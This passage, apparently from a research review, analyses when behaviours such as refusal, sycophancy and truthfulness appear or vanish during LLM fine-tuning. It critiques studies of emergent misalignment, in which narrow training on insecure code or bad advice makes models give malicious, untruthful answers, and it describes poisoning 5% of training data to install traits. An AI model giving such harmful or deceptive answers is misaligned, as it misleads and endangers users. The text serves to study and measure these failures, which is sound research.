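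To check that a small amount of data can install a trait, the team altered 5% of the prompts in both the SFT and DPO data for Llama-3.1-8B so that the favoured answers were, for example, more formal, cheerful or overconfident. This was enough to induce each trait. They changed the SFT data as well because DPO can hardly teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. The results compare only the original SFT model, the altered SFT model and the model after DPO, so they are again too coarse to show when during training the traits emerged.

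This matters for predicting when helpfulness emerges. If much of Olmo 3's gain in chat quality during DPO came from styling, an early rise in the win rate would show that the model had learned to look helpful, but its answers could become more correct only later or not at all.

### Released models and the developers' schedule

Across released models, refusal usually appears at SFT. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned checkpoints from several families on multilingual safety tests. The tuned models refused reliably, while the base models hardly ever did. Refusal of harmless prompts rose at the same stage. Together with the refusal direction in OLMo 2, this means that most of the change in refusal has often happened before DPO begins.

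Refusal appears at SFT because developers put refusals in the SFT data, so this result does not show that refusal comes first in the order of learning. If developers had left refusals out until DPO, refusal would have come later, or perhaps not at all, as in the failed Manacá runs. Sycophancy does not seem to have a fixed place in the order either, since it rose during mid-training in SmolLM3 and during SFT in Tülu 3.

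To remove the effect of the training schedule, developers would have to shuffle all the behaviours' examples together in fixed proportions and use the same loss throughout. They could then repeat the run with several seeds and several mixtures. If the order in which behaviours emerged stayed the same across seeds but changed with the mixture, it would come from the data. An order that stayed the same across both would be better evidence of something intrinsic to the behaviours or the pretrained model.

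The scores would also have to be independent of one another. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way to do this. A standard helpfulness rubric for AI agents, which act through software tools, referred to safety, so a safer agent could score as more helpful. After the researchers removed those references, helpfulness and safety were almost uncorrelated across the agents' recorded attempts at tasks ($R^2=0.01$). Under the original rubric, a jump in safety could have raised the helpfulness score at the same time.

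The number of test prompts limits how precisely a change can be dated. Suppose refusal climbs steadily from 20% to 90% over 200 steps, or 0.35 points per step. With 200 prompts, the standard error near the midpoint is about 3.5 points, which corresponds to 10 steps. With 16 prompts, it is about 12.5 points, or 36 steps. If honesty reached its midpoint 20 steps after refusal did, the smaller test could not reliably show which came first, even with a checkpoint saved at every step.

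## Tests of whether fine-tuned behaviour changes abruptly

Researchers often call sudden changes during training phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing, but the term is loose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representations, and notes that a capability can appear suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually. For fine-tuning, the strongest claims of abrupt change concern models trained on narrowly harmful data and models trained with different values of DPO's $\beta$.

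### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues soon produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in one case by training only a rank-1 LoRA adapter. According to Rao and colleagues, this work found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, visible inside the model as a rotation of the adapter. This would be close to an ideal case for staged learning theory, with one singular mode, one behaviour and one jump.

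Rao and colleagues tested the claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model by SFT on 6,000 questions about money, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, in three phases of about 700 steps. Some runs used harmful answers, then safe, then harmful again, and others used safe, then harmful, then safe. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them.

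Misalignment rose steeply once training on harmful advice began. After the switch to safe advice, it dropped within five steps (40 examples), and a second phase of harmful advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, harmful advice could misalign the model again. The abstract reports that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, though the paper gives less evidence for this than for the renewed vulnerability. Much of what looked like a lasting change in the model was therefore due to answer length.

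To measure rotation, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's movement over the five steps before a given step with its movement over the five steps after. Their measure is −1 if the adapter keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. It spiked near step 200 of the first harmful phase, but misalignment did not change at the same time. In the later phases the measure oscillated without a similar spike, and the swings grew from one phase to the next, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A weakness is that they compared the rank-1 adapter's rotation with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run.

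The behavioural measurements are also coarse. The team saved the adapter every five steps but describes scoring only every 25th checkpoint, which would give about six scores per phase, plus an extra one just after the switch. There are only eight questions, so if one goes from never to always drawing a misaligned answer, the misalignment rate rises by 12.5 percentage points. The experiment casts doubt on the rotation as a sign of misalignment, but it cannot show that misalignment itself develops gradually.

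StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful requests, showed no strong effect in these models. Emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to innocent questions, so its timing is poor evidence about when a model starts or stops refusing harmful requests.

### When misalignment sets in

Other groups have tracked misalignment with more models, more questions or closer checkpoints. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Each run had 43 steps, with a checkpoint about every five. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned under both seeds. The clearest sudden change was in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference in misalignment between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.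 By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task.

Schreiber and Goldstein also measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers. Five runs got significantly worse on both tests:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint before misalignment | Last checkpoint before untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | Step 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | Step 8 |
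| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | Step 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | Step 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | Step 32 |

Misalignment came first in three runs, untruthfulness came first in one, and in the fifth the order could not be determined from the checkpoints. The seed mattered too. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed truthful until step 20, and Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24. These steps mark when a difference became statistically significant, so a slow decline could also produce them, and they do not support a fixed order.

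The training data also affected when misalignment appeared. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task, compared with 38.6% of the reckless medical advice task. Medical advice overlaps with the test questions about harm, which could explain why misalignment appeared sooner on that task.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used the most closely spaced checkpoints. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical answers that were normal, mildly wrong or strongly wrong, and scored the model every two steps. With wrong medical answers, hallucination rose from step 2. The malice score, a continuous measure of malicious intent from 0 to 100, began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and by step 20 had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. This rise was fast, occurring within about 1% of training.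 With wrong mathematical answers, hallucination passed 60, but the malice score began to rise only at steps 160 to 186 and never reached 1.

Park and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an early sign of malicious behaviour, appearing 18 to 22 checkpoints before it. But the onsets they report for medical data are only six or seven checkpoints apart. They ran each condition once. The coherence of the medical models' answers to the malice questions also fell by 25%, so part of the change may reflect general damage to the model.

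In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) relate misalignment to the training loss instead of the step number. In most of their experiments with Qwen and Phi-4 models, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount. This is hard to reconcile with a single sharp transition. Misalignment could still have risen quickly over training steps in some runs, because the loss itself dropped quickly before levelling off.

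They also varied the learning-rate schedule to see whether any schedule would reach an equally low loss with less misalignment. With 24 test questions, some runs seemed to do so, with gaps of up to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest gap was about 4 points. Rao and colleagues used eight questions, so this result supports their warning about measurement and also applies to their own curves.

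The studies agree that the onset depends on the data and that misalignment can rise early and quickly. They disagree about whether the model undergoes an abrupt internal change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that the effect is robust. They found that different harmful datasets led to the same linear representation of general misalignment, and that this general solution had a lower loss and withstood perturbation better than a solution confined to the training topic. Both positions can be partly right, because training can reliably reach a solution without reaching it suddenly.

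### Different values of β

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for sudden changes in DPO itself. He trained three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5) at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 steps each. He scored the models on five abilities by comparing the length-adjusted log-probabilities of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the model favours the right answer.

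Mistral changed most sharply. Its logic score was positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. Qwen's scores changed smoothly. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative throughout, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold at three values of $\beta$. Its scores for sycophancy and output format did change.

Each ability had only two to four test items. At $\beta=0.01$, Mistral's logic score of +0.04 was the average of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model favoured the right answer on one item out of three. The three positive logic scores were 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, and at $\beta=0.006$ the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.13. The score's overall rise from about −0.6 at low $\beta$ to around zero, and its fall back to about −0.4, are larger than this noise. But the positive band has sharp edges mostly because scores near zero are classified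 as either positive or negative.

The experiment also varies $\beta$ rather than training time. Each value is a separate run from the same starting model, scored at the end, so two runs could both change gradually for 200 steps and finish on opposite sides of zero. A sharp boundary between values of $\beta$ matters to a developer choosing one, but it doesn't show when a behaviour appears within a run.

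Pollanen describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger "alignment pressure", which is hard to reconcile with its role of holding the model near the reference. His description has some basis because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. However, he used a version of Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, and a larger $\beta$ makes the weight on each pair shrink sooner. If the margins he reports include the factor $\beta$, the gap between the log-ratios was about 2,800 at the smallest $\beta$ (1.4/0.0005) and 83 at the largest (8.3/0.1). The model would then have moved furthest at the smallest $\beta$, where his description implies the least pressure. Later in the paper, he suggests that the pull towards the reference may dominate at high $\beta$.

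Pollanen also tested whether earlier training at a different $\beta$ affects the result, using five seeds of Mistral. One group trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. The first group's average logic score was +0.29 and the second's was −0.12 ($p=0.032$). The second group was also worse on output format ($p=0.021$), while the difference in sycophancy was not significant ($p=0.109$). He calls this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions.

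The evidence for hysteresis is thin. A rank-based test gave $p=0.0625$ for logic, the lowest value such a test can give with five pairs. A simple correction for testing three abilities would require $p$ below 0.017, and none of the results meets that. The larger problem is that the second group trained for twice as long. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether the earlier setting or the extra training did the damage. Even a difference that remained at the end of the second phase might fade if that phase were longer, so demonstrating hysteresis would require following both groups until their scores stopped changing.

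### Telling a learned transition from an imitation

A jump in a behaviour score could come from the scoring method, the learning rate, the data or a change in what the model has learned. Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the experiment:

| Source of the jump | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring method | Plot log-odds for each prompt | A steady slope replaces the jump |
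| Learning rate | Take smaller steps and plot against the sum of the learning rates | The jump spreads out or moves |
| Data | Match answer lengths, reshuffle, and train a harmless control | The jump moves or vanishes, or the control jumps too |
| Departure from a saddle point | Reduce the adapter's starting scale | A longer wait, then an equally steep rise |

Probabilities, like thresholds, can make steady progress look like a jump. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained small models to complete ten sentences with one particular word instead of a near-synonym, such as "longing" instead of "yearning", and scored them after every step. In a model with 360 million weights, the score for "longing" barely moved for nine steps, then jumped by 0.69 in one. Their measure of the gap between the two words'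 logits changed by only 0.009 in that step, so they attribute the jump entirely to the softmax.

That explanation is incomplete. In the same step, the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, an increase of 2.9 in log-odds. A softmax cannot produce that increase from a change of 0.009 in the actual logits. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated the gap from word vectors rescaled to length one, so it is not the gap between the model's actual logits. A plot of the log-odds would probably still have shown the jump.

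Their evidence on the learning rate is stronger. For another sentence, the score rose gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. A small LoRA adapter, which moves the model less per step, removed every jump in two of the three models they compared. In the third, Llama-3.2-1B, the scores for all ten sentences still jumped, for reasons they could not identify.

Learning rates can also affect when a change occurs without altering its shape. Many runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. A behaviour that improves from the start will then seem to start late, and plotting it against the running sum of the learning rates removes the delay. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment but kept 97.7% of the task performance. The simplest explanation is that the model completed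 only the first part of the same training trajectory, as it would have if they had stopped early.

Control datasets need care because harmless examples can have side effects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) paired 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with safe answers to the same prompts, and training on the safe answers produced almost no misalignment. Their benchmark uses 3,202 test items and scores eight behaviours separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in which behaviours had changed, so a jump in the overall rate could come from any one behaviour.

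A sudden change in the training data can also cause a jump in behaviour. When Rao and colleagues switched the data from harmful to safe answers, the gradient changed direction at once, so the behaviour could change quickly without a transition in the model. A stronger test would keep the data mixture constant.

A transition should also last. Comparing several checkpoints on each side of a suspected change, as Arnold and colleagues did, averages out the occasional unusual checkpoint. Repeating the run with more closely spaced checkpoints and other seeds would show whether the rise stays steep and how much its timing varies. If the rise also changes with the starting scale as the last row of the table predicts, that would be good evidence for the saddle explanation, but none of the experiments above varied the starting scale.

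### Losing a behaviour

Most of these experiments measure how a model loses good behaviour, while the theory of plateaus describes how a network learns something new. In the linear network, the two are very different. Suppose that a mode has reached its full strength of 1 and that new data set its target to zero. The mode equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2u^2, \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1+2t}.$$

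The mode loses half its strength by $t=0.5$, with no plateau, whereas growing from one millionth to half strength took until $t=6.91$. The decline then slows, and a tenth of the strength remains at $t=4.5$. If the original data return then, the mode regains half strength in 1.10 units of time. Huang, Chen and Dong likewise found that safety behaviour is lost quickly but incompletely, and is relearned faster than it was first learned.

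Data that teach the opposite behaviour can bring the plateau back. If the new target is −1, the mode has to pass through zero, where both of its weights are small and the saddle point lies. With $a^2-b^2=0.001$, the mode reaches −0.5 at about $t=7.9$ and spends about 5.3 of those time units between 0.05 and −0.05. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which solves the two-layer network for a range of starting weights, discusses this case as reversal learning. In a language model, this stall could look like a period when fine-tuning has removed the old behaviour but not yet established the new one.

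A model's behaviour may change abruptly even when its weights change gradually. If a model refuses a request with log-odds of 5, training can halve that margin and the model will still refuse 92% of the time. The refusal rate would then fall late and steeply, even though the margin began to shrink at the first step. A model that is only just learning to refuse has no such margin to lose.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence that recovery is incomplete. Training away a model's refusals on one topic also reduced its refusals on unrelated topics, and further training restored many of the lost refusals but not all. The remaining gap could be a lasting effect of the training path, or the recovery training could have been too short or used different data.

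Models may also lose behaviours in a different order from the one in which they acquire them. The theory suggested that honesty would be the last of the three behaviours to develop under DPO. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, hallucination rose before malicious intent, so something close to honesty was lost first. In three of Schreiber and Goldstein's five runs, truthfulness outlasted general alignment. A developer who wants to know when a behaviour emerges therefore has to measure it while the model is acquiring it, because the order in which behaviours are lost is a poor guide.
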